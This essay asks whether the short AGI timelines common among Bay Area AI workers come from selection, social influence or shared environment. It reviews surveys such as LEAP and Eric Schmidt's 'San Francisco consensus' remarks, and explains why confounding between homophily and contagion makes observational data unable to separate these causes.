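# Selection or social influence: why AI workers in the San Francisco Bay Area expect advanced AI soon

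## The belief, the place and the competing explanations

Many people who build artificial intelligence in the San Francisco Bay Area expect machines to match or surpass human experts at most intellectual work within a few years. Experts elsewhere tend to expect a longer wait, though how much longer depends on who is asked and how. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, have their headquarters in San Francisco, and people move there from all over the world to work for them, their rivals or nearby research groups. The region may have many believers because people who already hold this view move there, or because people arrive with ordinary views and change their minds. How much each explanation contributes affects how much weight outsiders should give to the agreement among insiders.

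Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and now invests in AI companies, calls the belief the "San Francisco consensus". He used the name in a speech in Washington on April 10, 2025, which Straight Arrow covered in *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. In a transcript of the speech, *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore* (2025), Schmidt forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) within three to five years and superintelligence, meaning computers smarter than all humans put together, within six. He said he chose the name because everyone who believed this was in San Francisco, and added, "It may be in the water."

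He set the idea out more soberly that December, in an essay for a Stanford-backed collection on the economics of AI. As Wladawsky-Berger (2026) recounts, Schmidt attributed three premises to most of the people leading AI development. They think ever-larger models will keep producing rapid progress, a pattern known as scaling laws. Many of them expect superintelligence in two to five years, and they expect enormous benefits. Only the second premise is a forecast of timing, though the first is much of the reason for it. Schmidt had spoken of "everyone" in the speech, but in *The San Francisco Consensus* he writes that the view is widespread, though not universal, in Silicon Valley and that many people in Europe are more sceptical.

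In March 2026 Schmidt reversed the joke, telling an audience that "everyone in San Francisco believes this — everyone I know, anyway" (Singju Post, 2026). The 2025 version is about where believers live, and it could be true even if there were only a thousand of them in a city of some 800,000 people who mostly disagreed. The 2026 version is about what residents believe, which is closer to what needs explaining, but Schmidt, a former head of Google, was generalising from people he knows.

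Schmidt doesn't fully share the consensus. In August 2025, he and Selina Xu wrote that the timing of AGI was uncertain and worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was alienating the public, as SFist reported. A month earlier, in Paris, he had described a group in San Francisco who expected the entire world to change in about three years. RAISE Summit's summary of the event, *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, gives his own estimate as about six. On a Moonshots Podcast (2025) episode recorded in Saudi Arabia, he said people in San Francisco expected superintelligence in three to four years, suggested "the weather or the drugs" as a cause, and again thought it would take longer. At Harvard in December 2025, he estimated that self-improving AI was four years away, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*. The Sociable quotes him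 explaining that people in San Francisco say two years and he doubles it.

The predicted event changes from one talk to the next, so the numbers are hard to compare. Where they refer to the same event, the predicted date has moved earlier. In April 2025 Schmidt reported an expectation of superintelligence "within six years", or by spring 2031. By March 2026 he was giving the San Francisco view as two to three years, or spring 2029 at the latest. These are one man's rough reports of what other people think, and they can't replace a survey.

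People outside the Bay Area also hold this belief. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all predicted AGI within five years. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, works in London. Working at a leading laboratory may therefore matter as much as living in a particular city.

### AGI and timelines

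AGI has no agreed definition. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that it is "a weakly defined term" (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, 2025). His own loose definition was a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Schmidt set a far higher standard in Washington, a system as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker and politician. A machine could meet Altman's standard years before it met Schmidt's. A workable definition between the two is AI that matches or beats skilled people at most intellectual work.

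A timeline is a person's forecast of when some stated level of AI will arrive. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists half a dozen events that people may mean by the word, including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, the point at which AI takes over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two people with the same expectations about AI can therefore name different years because they are forecasting different events.

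A single year also doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so a timeline is best stated as a set of probabilities. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, how likely it is that a burst of AI progress will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Yet Erdil's median date for full automation, the year by which he thinks the odds reach one in two, is 2040. A reporter could truthfully write that Erdil expects a long wait for full automation, or that he sees about a 20% chance of AI surpassing human experts in little more than two years.

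The single most likely year can also mislead. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, they gave 2027 the highest probability of any year, but their medians were somewhat later. This happens when probabilities peak early and then decline slowly over many later years. For comparing groups, a "short timeline" is one that gives at least even odds of AGI within about five years. Kokotajlo's forecast easily meets that definition, but Erdil's median for full automation is too late to meet it.

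### Three explanations

A hypothetical engineer moved from Toronto to San Francisco in 2022 and now thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI within five years. What probability would she give today if she had stayed in Toronto and everyone else's life were unchanged?

Under selection, she would still say 60%. Her belief, or whatever in her character and training produced it, came first, and the region has many people like her because they were more likely to move there, get hired or stay. Under social influence (some researchers call it contagion), she would give a lower number, because her colleagues and friends in San Francisco changed her mind. Under shared environment, she would also give a lower number, not because of other people's opinions but because she would have missed evidence that reaches people in San Francisco first, or incentives that people elsewhere lack.

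The effect of the move is the difference between the engineer's estimate after moving and what it would have been had she stayed in Toronto. Suppose her estimate was 20% in 2021, before she left, and later rose to 60%. AI advanced a great deal in those years, and people in Toronto noticed. If she would have reached 60% there as well, the move didn't change her estimate.

The place effect is the difference that living in the Bay Area makes to a person's belief, through either social influence or shared environment. Suppose, using invented figures, that Bay Area workers give AGI within five years a 60% chance on average, and similar workers elsewhere give it 30%. If the Bay Area workers would have averaged 50% if they had lived elsewhere, selection accounts for 20 of the 30 points and the place effect for the other 10. To divide those 10 points between social influence and shared environment,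 suppose the engineer has the same job, software and shares, but her colleagues hold the views of people in Toronto. The part of the shift that remains is due to shared environment, and the rest is due to social influence.

Schmidt has hinted at both parts of the place effect, social influence and shared environment. In Paris he said that his San Francisco acquaintances had "all basically convinced themselves" (Sadki, *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2025), which sounds like social influence. In March 2026 he attributed part of the belief to programmers watching AI overtake their skill, as he had watched it overtake his. A programmer can have that experience alone, so it belongs under shared environment.

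Homophily, the tendency of people who are already alike to form ties, can look like social influence. A newcomer who expects advanced AI soon may seek out housemates who agree, and a sceptic may find other sceptics. An observer could mistake this agreement for the result of persuasion, even if nobody has persuaded anyone. Homophily differs from selection because it affects who befriends whom within a group, not who is in the group.

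Social influence can also happen before anyone moves. A student in Toronto might read Berkeley blogs for three years, come to expect advanced AI soon, and then take a job in San Francisco. The student's belief came from social influence at a distance, but the student is still a case of selection when the question is how living in the Bay Area affects people. Many disagreements about "selection or contagion" may arise because one side is asking about the effect of living there and the other is asking where the belief came from.

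### Where each explanation can act

The explanations can act at seven points in a working life. The first is the decision to move to the Bay Area, and the last is the moment a researcher asks for a forecast. Any of them could contribute to the belief, but evidence is needed to determine how much each one does.

- Deciding to move. Someone who expects AGI in three years has a reason to abandon a doctorate and pay San Francisco rents. Someone who expects it in forty can finish the doctorate. This is selection, and it may work through temperament as much as through the forecast, if people with a taste for bold technological bets both move more readily and forecast earlier dates.
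- Being hired. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A person who thinks AGI is a century off has little reason to apply, and an interviewer may warm to candidates who take the mission seriously. Both add to selection.
- Daily contact. This is the main channel for social influence, with homophily deciding who meets whom. Pariser, in *What I Saw Around The Curve*, describes a Berkeley conference of about 350 AI insiders, which someone there likened to "snorting pure San Francisco". One attendee could sum up the general belief at the laboratories in a few lines: current methods will keep improving, new ones will arrive, and computing power will not run short. A newcomer could learn that in a minute. The same conference also gave a platform to Sayash Kapoor, who thinks self-improving AI is a long way off if it ever comes, so daily contact need not all push one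 way.
- Early access to models. Staff at a laboratory can use systems before the public does and see what those systems do to their own work. A senior official told the conference that AI now wrote 90% of the code at one leading laboratory. Another person there replied that the laboratories are unusually good at fitting models to their own needs and so underestimate the difficulty elsewhere. Evidence of this kind is real, but it may be a poor sample of the wider economy.
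- Pay and equity. Shares in an AI company give their owner a reason to find rapid progress plausible. The sums can be very large: Fortune's *Eric Schmidt* page carries an October 2026 headline about Schmidt's $20 billion windfall from Anthropic. That is shared environment, in the form of an incentive, though equity also feeds selection, since believers will more gladly take shares in place of salary.
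- Leaving. If people who come to doubt the short view drift away, those who remain agree more closely although none of them has changed their mind. The effect could run the other way if the most alarmed leave first. Quitting a laboratory is also different from quitting the region, and a person who does only the first may keep the same friends.
- Answering a survey. Enthusiasts may be readier to reply, and respondents may repeat the figure they hear at lunch instead of the one they would bet on. A gap can then appear in the answers that is wider than the gap in belief.

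The advantage of early access fades as information spreads. In November 2026 many people shortened their timelines after a report from inside Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Mowshowitz complained that the laboratories' own statements should have persuaded them months before. Soon afterwards Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of a Washington trade publication that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year. Outsiders may have changed their forecasts because they saw what insiders had already seen, which would support shared environment as the source of the earlier gap. But some may have trusted METR instead. That would be deference, which means adopting a forecast because a trusted person holds it, without judging the reasons oneself.

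The explanations can all be partly true, and they can reinforce one another. Believers who move to San Francisco make the local majority larger, a larger majority is more persuasive to the next arrival, and the city's reputation then draws more believers. This means the gap can't simply be divided into percentages. If the whole 10-point place effect in the invented figures is social influence, removing it would lower the Bay Area average from 60% to 50%. If instead the people who moved had been no likelier than anyone else to hold the belief, they would have started at 30%, and with fewer believers around to persuade them, they might have risen only to 35%, which is 25 points below the actual average. The two reductions add up to 35 points, but the gap is only 30, because 5 points depend on both selection and influence and are counted twice. Anyone who reports that selection "explains" some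 share of the gap therefore has to say what they are holding fixed.

None of this settles whether the belief is correct. The people who moved early may have been the first to read the evidence properly, or merely the most excitable. Colleagues pass on good arguments as well as fashions, and a worker can have both access to an unreleased model and a large block of shares. Schmidt said in Paris that agreement does not make the consensus true. In the December essay, he recalled that he and many others in Silicon Valley had been far too hopeful about the social effects of the internet.

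## Measuring the difference that needs explaining

The 30-point gap between Bay Area workers and similar workers elsewhere was an invented figure, and no published survey seems to measure the real gap. People could easily mistake several related surveys for such a measurement. Researchers have asked different kinds of experts the same question, and have asked different questions of groups that probably include many Bay Area residents. Depending on which results a reader picks, the gap appears to be almost nothing or about seventeen years.

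### What a sound comparison needs

To measure the gap, researchers would ask AI workers in the Bay Area and elsewhere the same question, with the same definition of AGI, all within a few weeks because opinions change quickly. Many people shortened their timelines in November 2026, so a poll of Toronto in October and a poll of San Francisco in December could differ even if workers in the two cities held the same views at any given time.

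The researchers would also need a sampling frame, which is the list of people they draw their sample from. With a list, they can see who didn't reply and check whether those people differ from the ones who did. They couldn't do this if they recruited people by posting a link on social media. They would also have to ask each person where they live, which adds one question to the survey.

The number of respondents also matters. Suppose that within each place, people's estimates of the probability of AGI within five years have a standard deviation of 30 points, so answers typically lie about that far from the average. With twenty respondents in each place, a measured gap of 30 points would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 49 points. With two hundred in each place, the margin would be about 6 points.

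### How far wording can move a forecast

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median date for even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The median date for even odds that machines would be able to take over every occupation was 2116.

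An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but researchers from the same pool put it 69 years later.

In the same survey, the median answers implied a 25% chance that AI would surpass people at all tasks by the early 2030s, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Yet the median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%. This is also odd, because AI research is one of the tasks people do, so the second event should be at least as likely as the first.

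These results suggest that many respondents form an answer in response to the question's wording rather than recalling a date they had already settled on. A question about jobs may make them think of nurses and plumbers when a question about tasks does not. If one pollster asked San Francisco engineers about tasks and another asked professors elsewhere about occupations, the results could show a Bay Area gap of decades even if the two groups held identical views.

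### The expert panel's date

The most detailed recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, chosen because policymakers might plausibly consult them: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and to members of the public.

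In the panel's eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, members forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same announcement gives a different threshold, "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, so anyone comparing surveys has to check the question respondents saw.

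Members first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, and gave the year as 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. When that chance is included, the probability of AGI by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the 50% mark in 2050 and the 75% mark in 2065, the date becomes about 2057. The calculation is rough, since it combines medians that may come from different people, but it shows that a small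 condition in the question can shift the date by seven years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's next wave, which dealt with catastrophes, cybercrime and similar dangers. No AGI date from the panel seems to have appeared since the spring forecast, which predates the rapid move to shorter timelines in November. Members' views had already shifted somewhat since the first wave.

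### Laboratory heads and safety leaders

Murphy and colleagues contrast their panel with the heads of the leading AI companies, who, they write, predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Altman said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

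Hassabis's forecast doesn't fit the range. In August 2025 he gave five to ten years, possibly at the lower end, which means 2030 to 2035. He is also the only one who works in London. With one person on that side of the comparison, we can't tell whether the difference reflects a small effect of location, an effect of working at Google DeepMind, or something particular to Hassabis.

The bigger problem is that company heads are not a sample of AI workers. They choose when to speak, their audiences include investors and recruits, and each uses their own definition of AGI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that experts had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress while company leaders had slightly overestimated it, but this is evidence about who was right, not about the size of the gap.

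A poll from February 2026 is closer to a survey of believers. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders working on risks to humanity's survival, asked attendees by what year they thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would exist. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and all fell between 2027 and 2045.

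That median is 17 years earlier than LEAP's, from a poll only two or three months older. The gap would be about 24 years if LEAP's date included the chance of no AGI before 2100. Some of this gap must be real disagreement, but the two groups also answered different questions. The summit defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted it. This definition is harder to meet than LEAP's in that it includes physical work, and one respondent would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. It is easier in other ways, because LEAP requires a product on the market that beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, and a majority of experts must acknowledge that it does. Outsiders can't tell which definition is harder to meet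 overall.

The attendees are also a poor sample for inferring anything about a region. People who think AGI is far off are unlikely to attend, wherever they live, just as they are unlikely to apply to OpenAI. One critic of the poll said the guests leaned towards the outlook of two hubs of AI safety work, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford, only the first of which is in the Bay Area.

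Even in this group, only 22% of respondents gave even odds of advanced AI by 2030, and a quarter had a median of 2031 or earlier. If the typical leader in AI safety had a median of 2033, then Schmidt's "everyone in San Francisco" may be an exaggeration, or it may refer to a different group or to people who use a less demanding definition of advanced AI.

### Why the professions look alike

Every LEAP member answered the same questions in the same weeks, which allows a direct comparison between professions. If people at AI companies expect much faster progress than others do, the difference should appear in the industry group's answers.

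In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 passed the usual 5% threshold, while chance alone would produce about 20.

This is the best evidence against a large gap between AI company staff and everyone else, and a reason to be more careful about claiming there is one. It is weaker evidence about the Bay Area, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even a complete split between those 20 and the other 56 would have moved the industry median only modestly. If all 20 had given earlier dates than the other 56, the median would have fallen about a third of the way through the 56 people's answers, ranked from earliest to latest, instead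 of halfway.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compare LEAP with their own survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They count 21 more industry members who worked at other prominent AI companies or had contributed to leading models. The rest came from searches of the research literature, referrals and other routes. The median industry member had 9,100 citations, compared with 2,200 for the economists, and far more than a typical engineer at a San Francisco laboratory has. These are distinguished scientists who work in companies, and they may have formed their opinions long before they took their present jobs.

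Many of the questions were also poorly suited to finding a difference in timelines. They covered matters such as AI's share of US electricity use in 2030, the proportion of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, and revenue from drugs that AI discovered. Power stations and regulators affect those numbers as much as AI's abilities do, so two people whose AGI timelines differ by fifteen years could easily give similar answers.

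Panel members disagreed a lot. Across the questions on which they could express uncertainty, differences between forecasters made up 51% of the total variation, and each forecaster's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. Profession accounts for little of that 51%. Where forecasters live might account for more of it or none, but the published comparisons are by profession, not city.

### The dispute over three scenarios

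One question in LEAP's first wave does concern the pace of AI in general. Members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, writes prize-worthy books and compresses years of research into months or days. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Murphy and colleagues cited the 23% figure to support their claim that most of the panel rejected the laboratory heads' dates.

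In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that the slow scenario was already very ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes. A panel member who expected AI to stall had no matching scenario to choose. Bouchard worried that the scenarios would anchor people, making them treat a great deal of progress as the least they could reasonably expect.

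Connacher Murphy, LEAP's lead author, replied that members had to choose the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some members had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true. Murphy accepted that wording can affect answers and added that the question was never meant to capture the extremes.

Bouchard's second objection was that members had forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, which is different from the probability that the scenario will happen. Suppose one member is certain that a fifth of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a one-in-five chance that everybody will choose it, and that otherwise nobody will. If the second member reports an average, both will write 20%, even though the first is sure that the rapid scenario will lose the vote and the second gives it a one-in-five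 chance of winning.

Murphy defended the method, saying it lets the Forecasting Research Institute reward accurate answers to a question that has no official answer. Researchers have studied such forecasts before, and the forecasts can work well when the group's collective judgment is good. But the institute accepted the point about how it reported the results. In December 2025 it revised the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario, and it made the same change to its public announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Bouchard credited a blogger known as titotal with persuading the institute.

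The correction weakens the 23% figure as evidence of how experts regard the laboratory heads' claims. It affects comparisons between professions less, because all the professions answered the same question, but the meaning of a five-point difference is no longer obvious. The later AGI forecast avoids this problem because members gave a probability and a year.

The three-option menu has another defect for measuring the Bay Area gap, which neither side discussed at length. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects AI to reach the rapid scenario only in late 2030 will both favour "rapid". Someone who expects a stall and someone who expects steady small gains will both favour "slow". The menu therefore merges different opinions at each end of the range, where San Francisco's believers and their strongest critics would be.

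### Staff at AI companies

Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios in the survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published as a working paper in March 2026. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they recruited economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. They asked respondents how likely it was that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for 2030.

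Company staff were recruited separately, but most of the paper's analysis pools the 27 company staff with 25 policy researchers as "AI experts", so it doesn't supply the missing comparison. On average this group gave the rapid scenario 16.1%, economists gave it 14.0%, and the public gave it 18.1%. If company staff gave it a much higher probability than economists did, policy researchers must have given it one low enough to bring the average down to 16.1%, but the pooled figures don't show whether this happened.

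The researchers also gave LEAP a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. The table shows the median probability of the rapid scenario in both surveys.

| Group | Karger and colleagues | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
| AI company and policy staff | 15% | 23% |
| Computer scientists | Not surveyed | 15% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 19% | 20% |

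Within each survey, the AI experts gave a higher figure than the economists, by five points in one and three in the other. Economists in LEAP gave a figure ten points higher than economists in the other survey, a larger difference than the gap between economists and AI experts in either survey. Karger and colleagues suggest two causes, the make-up of the samples and the later date of the LEAP survey. Either would be enough to invalidate a comparison between a Bay Area poll and one from elsewhere.

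LEAP's computer scientists gave the rapid scenario a 15% chance, less than the economists did. Technical knowledge on its own doesn't seem to make people expect rapid progress, at least among academics and other researchers of this standing.

### Who declines to answer

The Chicago survey also shows how serious non-response can be. Karger and colleagues sent about 2,209 invitations, counting duplicates, to people at AI companies. Thirty people (about 1.4%) completed the survey, and 27 met the criteria for inclusion. Of the invitations, 1,755 went to staff at heavily funded AI startups and 454 went out through the list of companies behind the leading language models.

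The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. An engineer who thinks AGI is two years away might consider it absurd to spend a working day forecasting the US labour force in 2050, or might think nothing could be more important. Either reaction would make people's timelines affect whether they responded, and with so few replies, even a weak effect could shift the average a long way.

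Karger and colleagues could check which economists had replied. North Americans made up 55% of the economists on the list but only 35% of those who took part, while Europeans were overrepresented. Reweighting the economists' answers to correct for this had little effect on the main results. The researchers didn't reweight the answers from AI company staff, because there were too few, and they caution that the figures describe only the people who took part. If Americans at AI companies were as reluctant to take part as American economists, the company sample could include few Bay Area staff, even though readers might take it to represent them. The paper reports the ages and genders of the company staff, but readers can't tell from these whether this happened.

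### Employer is a poor stand-in for place

None of these surveys of AI timelines breaks down its answers by where respondents live. Such a breakdown is practical, since the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, has compared Bay Area residents with other Californians in a survey about AI. But that survey covered the general public rather than AI workers, and it compared attitudes to AI rather than expected dates for AGI.

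Treating people at AI companies as the Bay Area group and everyone else as the rest of the world, for lack of better data, can overstate or understate the difference between the two places. Suppose, again with invented figures, that only living in the Bay Area affects people's forecasts, and that residents give AGI within five years a 60% chance while people elsewhere give it 30%. Suppose also that 70% of the AI company staff in a survey live in the Bay Area, along with 15% of the other experts, some of whom teach at Stanford or Berkeley. The company staff will average 51% and the others 34.5%, so the survey will show a gap of 16.5 points when the true difference between places is 30.

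Suppose instead that only the employer matters, so company staff give 60% wherever they live and everyone else gives 30%. The survey will show the full 30-point difference, and a reader who mistakes the effect of employer for an effect of location will attribute that difference to San Francisco, even though it would be just as large in London.

A survey could distinguish these cases by dividing people into four groups: laboratory staff in the Bay Area, laboratory staff elsewhere, other AI workers in the Bay Area, and other AI workers elsewhere. If place matters, the two Bay Area groups should give earlier dates than their counterparts in the same kind of job. LEAP's 20 frontier employees and the Chicago survey's 27 company staff are too few to split this way. A real difference in timelines between places is plausible, but without such data we can't tell whether it is two years or twenty.

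## Why a single survey cannot separate the two

Even a perfect measurement of the gap wouldn't show how it arose. In an invented group of 1,000 AI workers, 100 move to the Bay Area and 900 don't. A few years later, a researcher asks all 1,000 for their timelines, and everyone answers honestly. Sixty of the 100 movers (60%) have short timelines, compared with 135 of the 900 others (15%), a gap of 45 percentage points.

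Several histories could lead to those answers. If only selection was at work, 195 of the 1,000 people had short timelines to begin with, 60 of them moved along with 40 others, and nobody changed their mind. If only influence was at work, 150 people started with short timelines, and 15 of them moved along with 85 others. The movers were no more likely than anyone else to have short timelines when they left home, but 45 of the 85 adopted them after they arrived. In a mixed history, 165 people started with short timelines, 30 of them moved along with 70 others, and 30 of the 70 adopted short timelines after they arrived.

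| People with short timelines | Selection only | Influence only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 movers, before the move | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| Movers who convert after arriving | 0 | 45 | 30 |
| 100 movers, at the time of the survey | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 900 others, before and after | 135 | 135 | 135 |

The histories differ only in what the movers believed before they moved. The researcher's survey fills in only the bottom two rows, which are the same in every history. Asking the 900 others about their past wouldn't help either, because in every history 135 of them had short timelines all along.

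A bigger survey would not solve this problem. With 100,000 movers instead of 100, the researcher would know the 60% figure more precisely but still couldn't tell which history produced it. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that even an unlimited amount of this kind of data would not be enough to work out the answer. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, the economist Charles Manski (2006) calls such problems more fundamental to social science than the problems of small samples.

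"Influence" in this example means the whole effect of the place, including shared environment. Knowing what the movers believed before they moved wouldn't separate social influence from shared environment.

### How a hidden trait imitates influence

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proved that this difficulty arises in general, not just with tidy numbers, when researchers observe a social network without intervening in it. The paper begins with the question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" A child could truthfully say yes for half a dozen reasons, only some of which involve the friend's influence.

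Persuasion, shared environment or homophily could explain why two housemates in Berkeley both expect AGI within five years. They may share a habit of mind that no survey has recorded, such as a tendency to assume that trends will continue, and it may have drawn them both to each other and to the forecast. Shalizi and Thomas call this latent homophily, and their proof depends on it.

The proof uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Its variables translate to timelines as follows.

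| Symbol | Meaning | For AI timelines |
|---|---|---|
| i and j | Two people | A newcomer and her housemate |
| X | Lasting traits that nobody recorded | How far each of them trusts trend lines |
| Z | Lasting traits that the survey recorded | Age, subject of degree |
| Y(t) | The outcome at time t | Each one's probability of AGI within five years |
| A | A tie from i to j | Whether the newcomer counts the housemate as a friend |

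Each person's hidden trait affects her belief at every date, and her earlier belief affects her later one. The newcomer's and the housemate's hidden traits both affect whether they become friends. If they do, the housemate's earlier belief may affect the newcomer's later belief. This effect is the social influence the researcher wants to measure.

But a second route connects the same two beliefs:

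newcomer's later belief ← newcomer's trait → friendship ← housemate's trait → housemate's earlier belief

Because of this route, the housemate's forecast in January can predict the newcomer's forecast in June even if the two never discuss AI. A high forecast in January suggests that the housemate trusts trend lines. Friends tend to resemble each other, so the newcomer probably trusts trend lines too and is therefore more likely to have short timelines in June. Statisticians call this a confounding path, a connection that a researcher could mistake for cause and effect.

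*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) explains that the friendship in the middle of the path is a collider, a common effect of two causes. In the whole population, one person's trust in trend lines may be unrelated to a stranger's. Among pairs of friends, the two are related because that trust helped bring the friends together. Studying only pairs of friends therefore opens the confounding path.

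Comparing people who started with the same forecast doesn't fully account for whatever made them alike, because the hidden trait continues to affect their forecasts. Suppose the newcomer and the housemate both said 20% in 2021, as did a third engineer who distrusts trend lines. In 2023 a powerful model appears. The third engineer moves to 25%, while the other two move to 60%, the housemate in March and the newcomer, who was busy that spring, in May. To a researcher who has controlled for everyone's 2021 forecast, it will look as if the newcomer followed her friend. Ogburn gives a similar example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have ended their running careers. Pat gains weight within months and Lee gains it later in the year, but Pat's weight gain didn't cause Lee's.

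Shalizi and Thomas also found that controlling for the recorded traits doesn't separate selection from influence, and neither does adding a third person to the model or letting friendships and traits change over time. Even assuming that all relationships between variables are linear isn't enough.

The same problem affects the 1,000 workers if the hidden trait also makes people more likely to move. In a fourth history, 15 of the 100 movers are believers before the move, as in the influence-only history. Another 45 movers trust trend lines and would have shortened their timelines in 2023 wherever they lived, while none of the unconvinced people who stayed away trusts them. Surveys before and after the move would find 15 believers and then 60, the same result as if the Bay Area had converted 45 people, even though the move changed nobody's mind. The movers' earlier beliefs distinguish the first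 three histories only because, in all three, nobody would have changed their mind at home.

A researcher can close the path by measuring either the part of the hidden trait that shapes beliefs or the part that shapes friendships. Measuring what shapes beliefs would take a questionnaire on trust in trends, appetite for risk, reading habits and much else, and nobody could be sure the list was complete. Knowing what shapes friendships is easier if someone else decides who meets whom. Randomised exposure is valuable for this reason. When a laboratory assigns desks at random, a newcomer's habits of mind don't affect who sits beside her.

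Shalizi and Thomas also sketch a test that ignores who is friends with whom. A researcher splits the workers into two random halves and checks whether one half's earlier beliefs help predict the other half's later beliefs, after accounting for the second half's own earlier beliefs. The researcher repeats this with many random splits and averages the results. In their diagram, only influence can produce a positive result. They warn that the test may be too weak to detect much, and that it fails if a friend's hidden trait acts directly on the other person, for example if the housemate persuaded people through her general faith in trend lines rather than her forecast. The diagram also omits shared environment, so a model release that changed beliefs in both halves could be mistaken for influence. The test also needs beliefs from at least two dates, which a single survey doesn't collect.

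### How copying imitates a trait

Social influence can also be mistaken for selection. If people copy their friends and choose friends like themselves, a trait can appear to cause a belief when it has no effect on it. Arguments for selection are open to this error because they often rely on the claims that people of a certain temperament or training expect advanced AI soon and that the Bay Area attracts many such people.

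Shalizi and Thomas demonstrated the effect with a simulation. Each simulated person has one of two fixed traits and makes one of two choices, and people with the same trait are more likely to be neighbours in the network. A coin flip sets each person's first choice, so trait and choice start out unrelated. At each step, a randomly chosen person copies a random neighbour's choice or, very occasionally, makes the opposite one. After a few hundred steps, the two trait groups mostly make opposite choices.

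Suppose the traits are a degree in physics and a degree in philosophy, and the choices are short and long timelines. Physicists mostly know other physicists. After some years of copying, most of the physicists may have short timelines, and a survey would find that a physics degree predicts the belief. But in another run the philosophers could end up with the short timelines, so the survey would not show that physics disposes people to expect AGI soon, or that the region has many believers because it hires many physicists. In the run that Shalizi and Thomas plotted, the association was statistically significant in one direction and later in the other, although no one's traits had changed. When ties formed without regard to the trait, the associations were much smaller.

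They conclude that any two of homophily, copying and a real effect of the trait can together look like the third. So a correlation between temperament and timelines among people who already live in the Bay Area is weak evidence of selection. The same correlation would be stronger evidence among people who have not yet met.

### Why local averages don't help

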